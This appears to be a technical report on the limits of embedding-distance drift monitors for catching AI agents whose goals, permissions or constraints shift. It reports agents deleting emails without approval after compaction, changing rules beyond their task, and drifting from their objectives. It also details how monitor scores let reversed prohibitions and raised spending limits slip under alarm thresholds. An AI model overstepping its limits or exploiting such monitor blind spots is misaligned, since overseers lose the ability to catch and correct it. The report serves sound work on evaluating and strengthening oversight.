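# Limits of embedding-distance drift detection for catching goal shifts in AI agents

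## What is embedding-distance drift detection, and what counts as a goal shift?

Operators use embedding-distance drift detection to catch AI agents whose goals change in the middle of a task. A drift monitor turns the agent's current instruction, plan or output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures its distance from the embedding of a reference text, such as the agent's original instruction. If the distance passes a fixed limit, the monitor raises an alarm. The method takes little compute and works on any text. It is harder to establish whether a large distance means the goal has changed and a small one means it hasn't.

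### Agents, and why their goals change

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that use tools such as memory, a web browser or a computer interface to pursue goals, which users often specify in ordinary language. It lists customer service as one use.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. At each step, the model receives the user's prompt, the record of earlier actions and their results, and the contents of its memory. From these it produces one action, such as a search or a payment. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the loop starts again. The paper's running example is a cooking assistant that must find a healthy recipe and order the ingredients. It searches a database,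 asks the user to choose a dish, checks the pantry and places the order.

In a plain version of this loop, the user's goal exists only in the text that the model receives, so if that text changes, the goal can change with it. Long tasks routinely change the text because a model can take in only a limited amount at once (its context window). When a session nears that limit, the software has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original and continues from the summary, a process called compaction.

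Summaries lose some kinds of instructions more often than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions, then checked which ones the next summary kept. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building by re-reading its own files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Losses also accumulate because later summaries draw on earlier ones. On a benchmark with three anti-cheating rules, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93.

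In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent still follows a user's rule after compaction. They told it to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the rule. Across their wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such rules on average, far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues found for user constraints of all kinds. The set-ups differ a good deal, because Wang and colleagues mostly inserted rules into long filler conversations and used smaller models to summarise them. Both teams found that summaries lose some constraints, so the loss isn't unique to one set-up, but its rate depends heavily on the model and the session.

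The email experiment copies a real incident. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Summer Yue described giving an agent almost the same instruction for a large inbox. The inbox triggered compaction, the instruction disappeared, and the agent began deleting emails while Yue typed orders to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that the same workflow had run without trouble for weeks in a test inbox.

Goal shifts can also have causes other than compaction. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) separates drift that comes from untrusted data, such as a web page with a planted command, from drift that happens without an attacker. The second kind includes the gradual departure from an original objective, which *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured. It also includes drift that an agent picks up from another agent's history.

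### From a text to a distance

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model called an encoder assigns to a text so that a program can compare it with other texts. In *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, Baidya (2026) describes three steps: the encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes a vector for each token that also reflects the tokens around it, and combines these vectors into one, often by averaging them. The resulting embedding has a fixed length, typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, whether the text is a short order or a page of plans. In general, no single number in it represents a spending limit or the presence of a "not".

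*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) made embeddings practical for this kind of comparison. The language model BERT compared two sentences by processing them together, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million runs of the model, or some 65 hours. Sentence-BERT was trained to embed each sentence separately, which cut the time to about five seconds. A drift monitor saves computation in the same way. It embeds the reference text once, and each later check takes one run of the encoder and a little arithmetic.

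The encoder compresses each text separately before the comparison, so it cannot match the two word by word as BERT does. When Reimers and Gurevych tested both approaches on arguments about topics absent from the training data, separate embedding scored about 7 points lower than BERT.

The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

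The top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Let a = (1, 2, 2) stand for a reference text and b = (2, 1, 2) for a later one. The top line is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the bottom line is 9. The cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89, and the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, is about 0.11. A third vector c = (2, −1, 2) also has length 3, but its top line with a is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, so the similarity is about 0.44 and the distance about 0.56. Doubling every number in b would leave its similarity to a unchanged, because cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the vectors.

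A drift detector raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a set threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed monitor with a cosine-distance threshold of 0.4. At that threshold, b would pass and c would trigger the alarm.

The formula doesn't determine the right threshold, and there may be little room to place one. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), related texts typically have cosine similarities within a band 0.05 to 0.10 wide, even when they express opposite sentiments. Which texts the encoder places close together also depends on its training. Baidya points out that a model trained to place paraphrases together may not place a question near its correct answer, and therefore treats embedding distance as a proxy for similarity in meaning.

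### Intent, permissions and constraints

A goal shift is a change in an agent's operational intent, its permissions or its constraints.

Intent is what the agent is trying to achieve. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) classifies shifts in which a different objective replaces the original one, or the agent pursues a hidden side-task while continuing the original task. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a support agent asked to find out why one user cannot log in. It decides that the password policy is at fault and starts changing the rules for other people in the organisation.

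Permissions are what the agent may do. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts overreach by what the agent exceeds:

- data, as when it reads records that the task does not need;
- tools, as when it calls one outside the authorised set;
- scope, as when its actions affect third parties;
- time, as when it schedules follow-up work that nobody approved.

Each step can look reasonable while the sum of them crosses the boundary.

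Constraints are what the agent must or must not do. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as one whose removal leaves the main task the same but makes different behaviour acceptable. It stays in force until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends. Their example is a request to email Sarah about being late, with the added condition that the user sees every draft first. The request still reads as complete without the condition, which helps explain how a summary can omit it without looking defective.

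Many other changes are harmless. A faithful rewrite changes an instruction's wording but keeps what it requires. A change of topic may only mean that the agent has reached a different part of the job, and a subtask can look unlike the task it serves. Siu and colleagues contrast the cooking assistant's pantry check, a legitimate subtask, with the same assistant adding a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a brand of pan. Adding the skillet is drift because the user authorised buying ingredients and the agent is spending money on something else. Both actions are about cooking, so topic alone does not separate them.

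Users also change their minds, and an agent that follows them has not drifted. Siu and colleagues count a new objective as a violation when it lacks explicit approval from an authenticated source, meaning someone whose identity and authority the system has checked. One of them reviewed all 45 attack tasks in two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and found for each task an ordinary situation in which a real user would ask for the same action.

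Cosine distance depends only on the two texts being compared, so an approved edit and an unapproved edit with the same wording get the same score. An operator can guard against false alarms by replacing the reference text whenever an authorised person changes the instruction, but that protection comes from the approval record rather than the distance measure.

### The refund agent

Suppose that an online shop gives its customer-service agent this instruction:

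> Issue refunds up to $50. Ask a manager before any larger refund. Do not export customer records.

Here are five ways in which the text might change during a long session.

| Change | Resulting text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $50 becomes $500 | "Issue refunds up to $500." | Wider permission: ten times the money without a manager |
| "Ask before" becomes "tell after" | "Tell a manager after any larger refund." | Lost constraint: the manager hears of the refund but can no longer prevent it |
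| The last sentence disappears | (nothing about records) | Lost constraint: no rule against exporting records remains |
| "Do not" disappears | "Export customer records." | Reversal: a prohibition becomes an order, and the agent has a new task |
| Faithful rewrite of the whole | "You can return as much as $50 to a buyer. For anything above that, check with a manager first. Never take client files out of the system." | None |

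The original has 17 words. The first edit changes one word and the second changes two. Deleting the last sentence removes five words, and deleting "do not" removes two. The faithful rewrite keeps only four of the original words ("$50", "to", "a" and "manager"), but it is the only version that should not trigger an alarm.

The agent in the example can also change what it does while its instruction stays the same. If it writes to a courier about a lost parcel, that is a subtask. If it starts talking customers out of refunds they are due, its intent has shifted. If the shop's owner raises the limit to $500 for a week, the first row of the table describes an ordinary business decision.

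### How to score a monitor

Testers judge a drift monitor on cases where they already know whether the agent's goal shifted. The distances below are made up to show the arithmetic and are not measurements of the refund variants.

- Four goal shifts: 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70
- Four harmless changes: 0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.45

The detection rate is the share of goal shifts that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless changes that raise one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes that raise no alarm.

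| Alarm above | Detection rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.625 |
| 0.28 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| 0.80 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 |

At 0.80 the monitor never fires, and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the level of chance. Its ordinary accuracy can still be high, because if 990 of 1,000 texts are harmless, a monitor that never fires is right 99% of the time. The documentation for *balanced_accuracy_score*, a function in the scikit-learn software library, therefore recommends balanced accuracy for data in which one class is much larger than the other.

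AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. Google's *Classification*, a page from a machine-learning course, describes it as the probability that a detector ranks a random true case above a random harmless one. There are 16 such pairs here. The shift at 0.10 ranks above one harmless change, the shift at 0.30 ranks above three, and the other two shifts rank above all four. The detector therefore ranks 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, giving an AUROC of 0.75.

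Swapping the labels, so that harmless changes have the larger distances, lowers the AUROC to 0.25. A value below 0.5 means that goal shifts tend to rank below harmless changes. Reversing the predictions, which is the course page's remedy for such a classifier, would not work for a drift monitor. The reversed rule would raise an alarm at small distances, so it would flag unchanged instructions, which have a distance of zero.

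For the refund agent, a useful monitor needs an encoder that places all four harmful versions farther from the original than the faithful rewrite, with enough of a gap to set a threshold between them. Frias concluded from the audit that cosine scores follow wording far more strongly than meaning, and in this example the harmful versions are worded more like the original than the faithful rewrite is. The central question is whether embedding distance tracks goal shifts, meaning changes in what the agent is trying to do, may do, or must not do.

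## How do existing drift monitors turn text into an alarm?

The designer of a drift monitor chooses which text to embed, which reference to compare it with, and how large a distance should raise an alarm. Many published monitors combine the embedding distance with other measurements in a single score. In some, the distance has so little weight that even its largest possible value could not raise an alarm by itself.

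### Which text to embed

A monitor can embed the instruction itself. When software rewrites an agent's instruction, the guard that Frias audited compares the new version's embedding with the original's. Such a guard would check every change in the refund agent's table. But it has nothing to compare when an agent departs from an unchanged instruction.

Some drift monitors embed the agent's outputs and compare them over time, as Rath (2026) does in *Agent Drift*. Because outputs also vary between subtasks, Rath compares only responses to equivalent inputs, such as two requests for the same kind of refund. This removes much of the ordinary variation, but it works only if similar requests recur.

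A monitor can also use the agent's own account of its work. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SEPM*, describe a system for teams of agents that compares each agent's current goal with the goal its manager assigned. This approach depends on the agent describing its goal accurately.

A less obvious candidate is *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), which proposes measuring the distance between an agent's stored memory and a trusted reference ledger, because repeated summarising can distort the memory. Another, *Nautilus Compass* (2026), embeds the user's prompts and compares them with fixed descriptions.

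### Choosing the reference

Engineers who monitor sensors and production lines also have to choose what to compare new data against. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) reviews methods for detecting a change in the process that generates a stream of data. A fixed reference window keeps the same data until someone resets it. A growing window keeps its starting point and adds new data, while a sliding window moves forward with the stream. For an agent, the original instruction is a fixed reference, and the previous step is the shortest possible sliding window.

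*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses the previous step. It defines an agent's drift in round t as

D(t) = d(y(t), y(t−1))

where y(t) is the agent's output in that round and d is a distance between embeddings. A sudden change produces a large value. A slow one may never do so, because each new text becomes the reference for the next.

Suppose every rewrite of an instruction turns its embedding by 10 degrees in the same direction, and the monitor raises an alarm when the cosine distance exceeds 0.4.

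| Rewrite | Distance from previous version | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 3rd | 0.015 | 0.134 |
| 5th | 0.015 | 0.357 |
| 6th | 0.015 | 0.500 |
| 9th | 0.015 | 1.000 |

Comparing each rewrite with the original raises an alarm at the sixth rewrite, but comparing it with the previous version never does, even though the embedding of the ninth rewrite is at right angles to that of the original. Real rewrites won't all move the embedding in the same direction, so its distance from the original would usually grow more slowly, but the distance from the previous version still wouldn't show how far the text has drifted from the original.

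*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compares each version of a self-improving model with the initial one, because differences between neighbouring versions are noisy and the noise can hide a long-term trend.

A score that compares each output with the previous one can fall to zero even while the agent stays off course. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift in a conversation as levelling off at a steady distance from goal-consistent behaviour. If an agent's outputs settle this way, consecutive outputs may be very similar. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* warns that the outputs of a group of agents may stop changing because the agents have all converged on the same false belief.

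Comparing longer stretches, or windows, of data helps detect gradual drift. However, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), large windows may miss rapid changes, while small windows are better at catching sudden drift but may miss gradual drift.

Fixed references, by contrast, go out of date. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually make every day look anomalous. It recommends weekly rolling windows for agents under active development, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. But a rolling baseline absorbs slow changes whether or not they are authorised. The AWS guidance concerns measurements such as how often an agent picks each tool, but the same trade-off applies to embeddings. Updating the reference only after an approved edit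 avoids both problems for instructions, but outputs rarely have an approval record.

A monitor can also compare a text's embedding with the average embedding of many earlier texts. Averaging reduces the effect of any one unusual text, but the result may not resemble anything the agent normally writes. For example, if a typical message about refunds has the embedding (1, 0) and one about parcels has (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a cosine distance of 0.29 from each. If the monitor's limit is 0.4, normal messages would already be most of the way to it.

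### Setting the limit

The simplest limit is a constant, such as the 0.4 in the guard that Frias audited. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used libraries for building agents, also ship constants for related text comparisons. A constant does not adjust for how much harmless texts vary. Hinder and colleagues point out that raw difference scores depend on both the method and the data, so a detector needs to put them on a common scale. Detectors often do this by estimating how large a difference would arise by chance if nothing had changed.

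*Recursive Governance* (2026), which proposes a framework for detecting drift in systems of agents, sets its alarm limits with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples data to estimate how much a result varies by chance. The results depended heavily on how the limits were calibrated. One calibration, based on splitting the data in half, put three unchanged agents more than 20% over their limits. It also set the limit for another group at 0.126, high enough to understate the drift of one agent. A calibration that better matched the comparison being made lowered that limit to about 0.052. All ten unchanged agents then passed, and all seven agents with artificially injected drift scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times their limits. Drift that large is easy to detect, so these results are a poor guide to how the monitor would handle a one-word change in a permission.

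Designers can also fit the limit to labelled examples. Sahoo and colleagues choose the value with the best F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. *Nautilus Compass* calibrates its limits on 100 synthetic prompts. A fitted limit depends on its examples, so if none of them reverses an instruction with a small edit, the fitting process cannot account for such edits.

### Twelve measurements in one index

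Rath's Agent Stability Index combines 12 measurements, in four groups, into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. A low score triggers the alarm.

| Group | Group weight | Measurements | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs; stability of reasoning; calibration of confidence | 0.100 |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of tools; parameters | 0.083 |
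| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement; efficiency of handoffs; adherence to roles | 0.083 |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention | 0.067 |

The index is the weighted sum of the group averages:

ASI = 0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tools + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × boundaries

Rath uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline, then computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions. An alarm is raised when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row, which cover 150 interactions if they don't overlap. The delay filters out brief fluctuations, but an agent could export a customer database in a single action before the alarm is raised.

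Embeddings affect the index through the similarity of outputs, which has a weight of 0.10. If this similarity fell from 1 to 0 while the other 11 measurements stayed perfect, the index would drop to 0.90, which would not trigger an alarm. A more realistic fall, from 0.95 to 0.60, would lower the index by only 0.035.

A serious change in the refund agent's permissions could go undetected. Suppose its refund limit rises from $50 to $500. The agent still calls the same refund tool in the same order, but with larger amounts, so the change shows up mainly in the tool parameters. If the tool-parameter measurement and output similarity both fell to 0, the index would be 0.90 − 0.083, or about 0.82. If the measurement for human intervention also fell to 0, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is still not below the alarm threshold. None of the 12 measurements checks whether the agent had permission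 to pay $500.

The evidence for the index comes from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, which derived the correct answers from the simulation's settings. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions, so an operator cannot use them to estimate how often the index would catch a real agent whose goal had changed.

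Rath suggests that embeddings are probably less sensitive than human judges to subtle changes in meaning. This is plausible, but the support for it here is thin. Response consistency fell by 45% over 500 simulated interactions, compared with 46% for behavioural boundaries.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) computes a composite drift score without text embeddings. It gives a weight of 0.6 to compliance with explicit constraints and 0.4 to changes in the agent's mix of actions. Averaging across constraints can still hide a breach. If an agent has ten equally weighted constraints and completely violates one, its drift score rises by only 0.06 (0.6 × 0.1).

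### Why SAHOO's semantic term cannot raise an alarm alone

SAHOO monitors a model that repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers. Its Goal Drift Index compares each revised answer with a baseline answer from the initial model:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional

The lexical term measures changes in word frequencies. The structural term covers features such as length, line count and the presence of code blocks. The distributional term compares a collection of recent embeddings with a baseline collection. The semantic term is half the cosine distance between the two answers:

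semantic = (1 − cos) / 2

A cosine can be as low as −1, so the distance can be as high as 2, and halving it keeps the term between 0 and 1. The index raises an alarm when it exceeds 0.44.

| Cosine similarity | Semantic term | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.0076 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.076 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Frias, using a different encoder, measured a cosine similarity of 0.96 between an instruction and its reversal. In SAHOO, that similarity would contribute less than 2% of the score needed for an alarm. Even two embeddings pointing in exactly opposite directions would add only 0.38 to the drift score, so the semantic term can never raise an alarm by itself. A lasting change in meaning could also raise the distributional term, which uses embeddings too, but a single altered answer would affect that term less because it compares whole collections.

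Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to human labels of drift from a small calibration run. They give the size of that run as six tasks in one part of the paper and 18 in another. They then ran the system on 189 tasks, with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B revising its answers for up to 20 cycles. Separate checks tested the answers against explicit constraints, such as a ban on fabrication.

| Type of task | Mean Goal Drift Index | Constraint violations |
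|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.354 | 170 |

Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident claims. Yet the mean index on the truthfulness tasks was well below 0.44, and only 0.034 above the mean for coding, where the checks found no violations. That gap is less than a third of the standard deviation within each type of task, which was about 0.12.

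The index varied so much that some truthfulness tasks probably crossed 0.44. A fabrication may also not be a goal shift, because the model may have fabricated in its first answer too. Still, the separate checks detected many broken constraints in a group of tasks whose average index would not have triggered an alarm.

The paper's totals also need some caution. It gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another, and only the higher figure matches its count of 173 out of 189. The number 170 also recurs, both as the count of quality regressions and as the count of tasks that had none, though this may be coincidence.

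### Adding a model's judgement

Liu and colleagues recognise that similar descriptions can call for different actions. Their example is finding a restaurant and booking one. SEPM therefore adds an LLM judge to its text comparison:

D = 0.55 × (1 − sim) + 0.45 × (1 − J)

Here, sim is the similarity between the agent's current goal and its assigned goal. J is a score from 0 to 1 that gpt-5-mini gives for how consistent the two goals are. The model also receives the overall objective and its constraints. SEPM starts a correction when D exceeds 0.35.

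The text comparison uses feature hashing instead of a trained encoder. Feature hashing is a fixed calculation that assigns pieces of text to positions in a vector, which here has 256 entries. The vector does not encode that "refund" and "return" are related, so the similarity depends on shared wording.

We can see how this affects the refund agent by treating its instruction as the assigned goal, using the cosine between plain word counts as sim, and assuming that each distinct word has its own position in the count vector.

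| Current goal | sim | Text part of D | Judge score that triggers a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 1.00 | 0 | Below 0.22 |
| $50 becomes $500 | 0.94 | 0.03 | Below 0.29 |
| "Do not" disappears | 0.94 | 0.03 | Below 0.30 |
| Faithful rewrite | 0.22 | 0.43 | Any score |

When "do not" disappears, SEPM catches the change only if the judge gives a very low score. A score of 0.4 would give a total of 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30, and the order to export customer records would pass. The faithful rewrite triggers a correction even if the judge gives it a perfect score. This false alarm depends on how SEPM bounds its similarity measure. If it rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1, the text part for the rewrite halves to 0.22, and a high judge score would keep the total below the limit. Rescaling would make the missing "do not" even harder to catch, because it would shrink that text part too.

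SEPM also compares the agents' plans and looks for conflicts between the facts they report. A problem in any of the three areas starts a correction, so a good goal score cannot cancel a bad plan score. However, the plan score can also be diluted, because it divides the number of changed actions and dependencies by the size of the combined plan. One changed action in a chain of ten steps with nine links scores 1/19, or about 0.05, well below the limit of 0.40.

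Adding these checks to the rest of the system raised benchmark scores by 2.98 points on simulated household tasks, 4.31 on web tasks and 9.34 on office tasks. Liu and colleagues ran each condition once. The tests measured all the checks together, so they do not show how often the goal alarm was right or whether the text comparison helped.

### Scores for whole conversations and batches of records

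The Intent Drift Score measures drift over a whole conversation. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, builds it from semantic, structural and temporal signals and makes it "prefix-monotone", so it cannot fall as the conversation grows. Slow change can therefore accumulate, but the score also stays up when an agent returns to its task. The paper reports a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings, which is good evidence that the score follows what people perceive as drift in ordinary dialogues. Even with a high overall correlation, it could still miss rare edits that change one crucial word.

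IBM's *Embedding drift evaluation metric* (2025) describes a measure for large batches of records. The software trains an auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, on baseline embeddings. It then calculates cosine and Euclidean distances for new outputs and sets an outlier limit from the distribution of distances. The metric is the percentage of records beyond that limit.

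The operator sets a second threshold, which IBM's *Configuring drift v2 evaluations* describes as a value between 0 and 1 for each metric. The dashboard shows an alert when a metric exceeds its threshold. Suppose an operator chooses 0.05 and evaluates 1,000 records. An agent that exports customer data once would raise the metric by at most 0.001, even if the software correctly classed that output as an outlier. An alert would require more than 50 outliers in the batch.

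## Why can an instruction be reversed while its embedding barely moves?

An encoder's training determines which differences between texts produce large distances. Texts about the same topic usually get similar embeddings, and few training examples teach the encoder to separate texts that differ only by a "not", a changed number or a weaker verb. A reversed instruction keeps the original's topic and nearly all its words, so the two embeddings are close.

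### How encoders learn what counts as similar

Most encoders learn by contrastive training, which Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, describe as minimising the distances between similar texts and maximising those between dissimilar ones. The similar texts come in pairs, such as a question with its answer or a sentence with its paraphrase. Developers often take the dissimilar texts from the same batch, the group of examples that the model processes together. In a batch of B pairs, each query has one correct partner, and the partners of the other B − 1 queries serve as wrong answers (*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, 2026).

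Training adjusts the encoder to reduce a number called the loss. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, use a common version, which for a single text q is

loss = −log [ e^sim(q, p) / (e^sim(q, p) + Σ e^sim(q, n)) ]

Here p is the correct partner, each n is a wrong one, and sim is cosine similarity. The loss falls when q moves closer to p or further from any n.

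Let q be "Do not export customer records" and p be "Never take client files out of the system". Suppose the batch holds two wrong partners, one about football and one about a hotel booking. If the cosine similarity to q is 0.8 for p and 0.1 for each of the others, the loss is 0.69. The encoder can reduce this loss by distinguishing topics alone, because nothing else in the batch is about customer data. If the batch also includes "Export customer records" as a third wrong partner, with a similarity of 0.95, the loss rises to 1.15, and training pushes the encoder to separate the order from the prohibition. A batch of unrelated pairs will rarely contain such a sentence.

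A hard negative is a wrong match that closely resembles the right one. Some newer encoders are trained on hard negatives. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, describes methods in which a language model writes texts that contradict the original. Such training can work very well on the kinds of edits it covers. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) tested whether a widely used encoder placed a term closer to its correct definition than to a negated one. Its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance. After further training on synonyms, definitions and five kinds of altered definition, its AUROC rose to 0.980. But the test altered definitions by the same rules as the training, so the score is weak evidence of how well the encoder handles other kinds of edits.

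Mohr and colleagues also point to a cause outside the training data. An encoder has to fit the role of every word into one vector, and a single similarity function has to handle every kind of relation between texts. Even a well-trained encoder may therefore lose some distinctions to preserve others.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that text pairs with similar words but different meanings get inflated similarity scores, and that the usual training of embedding models reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

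### Negation and antonyms

The problem is older than today's encoders. Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, trained several models on 1.7 million biomedical articles and compared their scores with experts' ratings of sentence pairs. Their best single model matched the ratings well, with a correlation of 0.819. On a small set of contradictions, the same model gave these average cosine similarities:

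| Sentence pairs | Number of pairs | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Highly similar, according to experts | 11 | 0.652 |
| One sentence negates the other | 13 | 0.930 |
| One word replaced by its antonym | 7 | 0.968 |

All six models rated the contradictory pairs as more similar than the truly similar pairs, though for one model the gap between similar and negated pairs was only 0.007. The samples are tiny, and Blagec and colleagues ran no significance test. Still, the table shows that a model can do well on a general similarity benchmark and badly on contradictions.

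Newer encoders handle negation better, but still far from perfectly. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters scored its similarity to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. One encoder, gte-base-en-v1.5, scored that paraphrase at 0.82 and a plain negation of the original at 0.94. Eight of the nine encoders in the example scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally.

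Over a whole dataset, the encoders did better than this example suggests. When human raters judged two sentences almost equivalent, the original was closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in 77.25% of cases. When raters judged them only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer to the original than the paraphrase was in 51.57% of cases.

Larger models don't reliably solve the problem. Cao also used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, in which an encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three sentences that combine negations with antonyms. Random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time.

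| Encoder | Correct |
|---|---|
| Two older encoders, average | 33.3% |
| Eight newer encoders, average | 58.6% |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct (LLM-based) | 55.0% |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R (LLM-based) | 58.5% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct (LLM-based) | 81.8% |

The best LLM-based encoder is far ahead, but the other two do no better than the average of the newer, smaller encoders. An operator therefore can't assume that an encoder will do better because it is built on an LLM.

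Adding "not" to a sentence can move its embedding less than adding harmless padding does. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) edited a long sentence from US regulations which said that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while changing it to "may not" gave 0.98. The harmless edit added two words and the negation added one, so the encoder's scores followed the amount of new text. This is only one sentence and one encoder, but the same kind of edit can turn a permission into a prohibition.

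Many of these tests mix the effects of meaning and wording, because a negation usually changes a word or two while a paraphrase changes many. Frias warns that such comparisons can make an encoder seem unable to detect negation when it is mostly responding to word overlap. To find out whether embeddings do contain information about negation, researchers need tests that match the overlap. A drift monitor, however, compares texts without matching their overlap, so it will often score a reversal that changes few words as a smaller change than a paraphrase.

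Cao found that embeddings contain some of the information needed to tell negations from paraphrases. When Cao gave more weight to the numbers in an embedding that had separated the two in 200 examples from SemAntoNeg, the average score of the eight newer encoders rose by about 14.5 percentage points. Weights learned from simple negations raised the average on SemAntoNeg by only 2.4 points, so the method depends on having examples similar to the edits it will be used to detect.

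Retraining the encoder can do more, but it can also make ordinary retrieval worse. Truong and colleagues trained one on sentences that GPT-3.5 had negated or hedged. Its score on NevIR, a search test with pairs of contrasting documents, rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, where chance is 25%, but its average score on ordinary retrieval tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8. An operator could accept that loss in an encoder used only to monitor drift, but probably not in one that also runs the agent's search.

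### Amounts and limits

Raising the refund agent's limit from $50 to $500 changes only a number. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well encoders handle numbers, using 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For example, if the question asks who owns over 15% of a company, an answer that mentions a 20% stake should be embedded closer to the question than one that mentions a 5% stake.

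Across 13 encoders and 18 number formats, accuracy averaged 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. LLM-based encoders averaged 0.56 and older designs 0.51. Accuracy was highest, at 0.62, for numbers such as 0.8. For three-digit whole numbers, the format of the new refund limit, it averaged 0.506.

This test requires more than a drift monitor needs. To place "20%" nearer to "over 15%", an encoder has to capture some of the comparison's meaning, whereas a monitor only needs the embedding of "$500" to be noticeably far from that of "$50". Opitz and Michail ran a test closer to the monitor's task. They embedded short phrases such as "5 meters" and checked whether distances between the embeddings followed the real differences in length, mass, volume and time.

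The 24 encoders ranked 68.1% of the comparisons correctly on average, and the best ranked 75.4% correctly, where chance is 50%. Two popular encoders gave 2.5 metres a higher similarity to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. For whole numbers too, similarity tended to track how alike the numbers were as text more than how close they were in value. By the same pattern, changing $50 to $500 might move an embedding less than changing $50 to $49, though Opitz and Michail did not test money or full instructions.

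Size didn't help here either. Of three Qwen3 encoders, the largest was the least accurate, by about one percentage point. Reweighting the embedding dimensions, which had helped with negation, raised average accuracy on held-out examples only from 66.9% to 68.4%. Reweighting is therefore unlikely to make a general encoder a reliable check on spending limits.

### From "must" to "should"

Changing "The agent must ask a manager" to "The agent should ask a manager" turns an order into an instruction the agent has some room to skip. Linguists call this a difference in modal strength. Few studies have tested encoders on obligations, but Truong and colleagues studied the closely related case of hedging, which weakens a factual claim instead of a duty.

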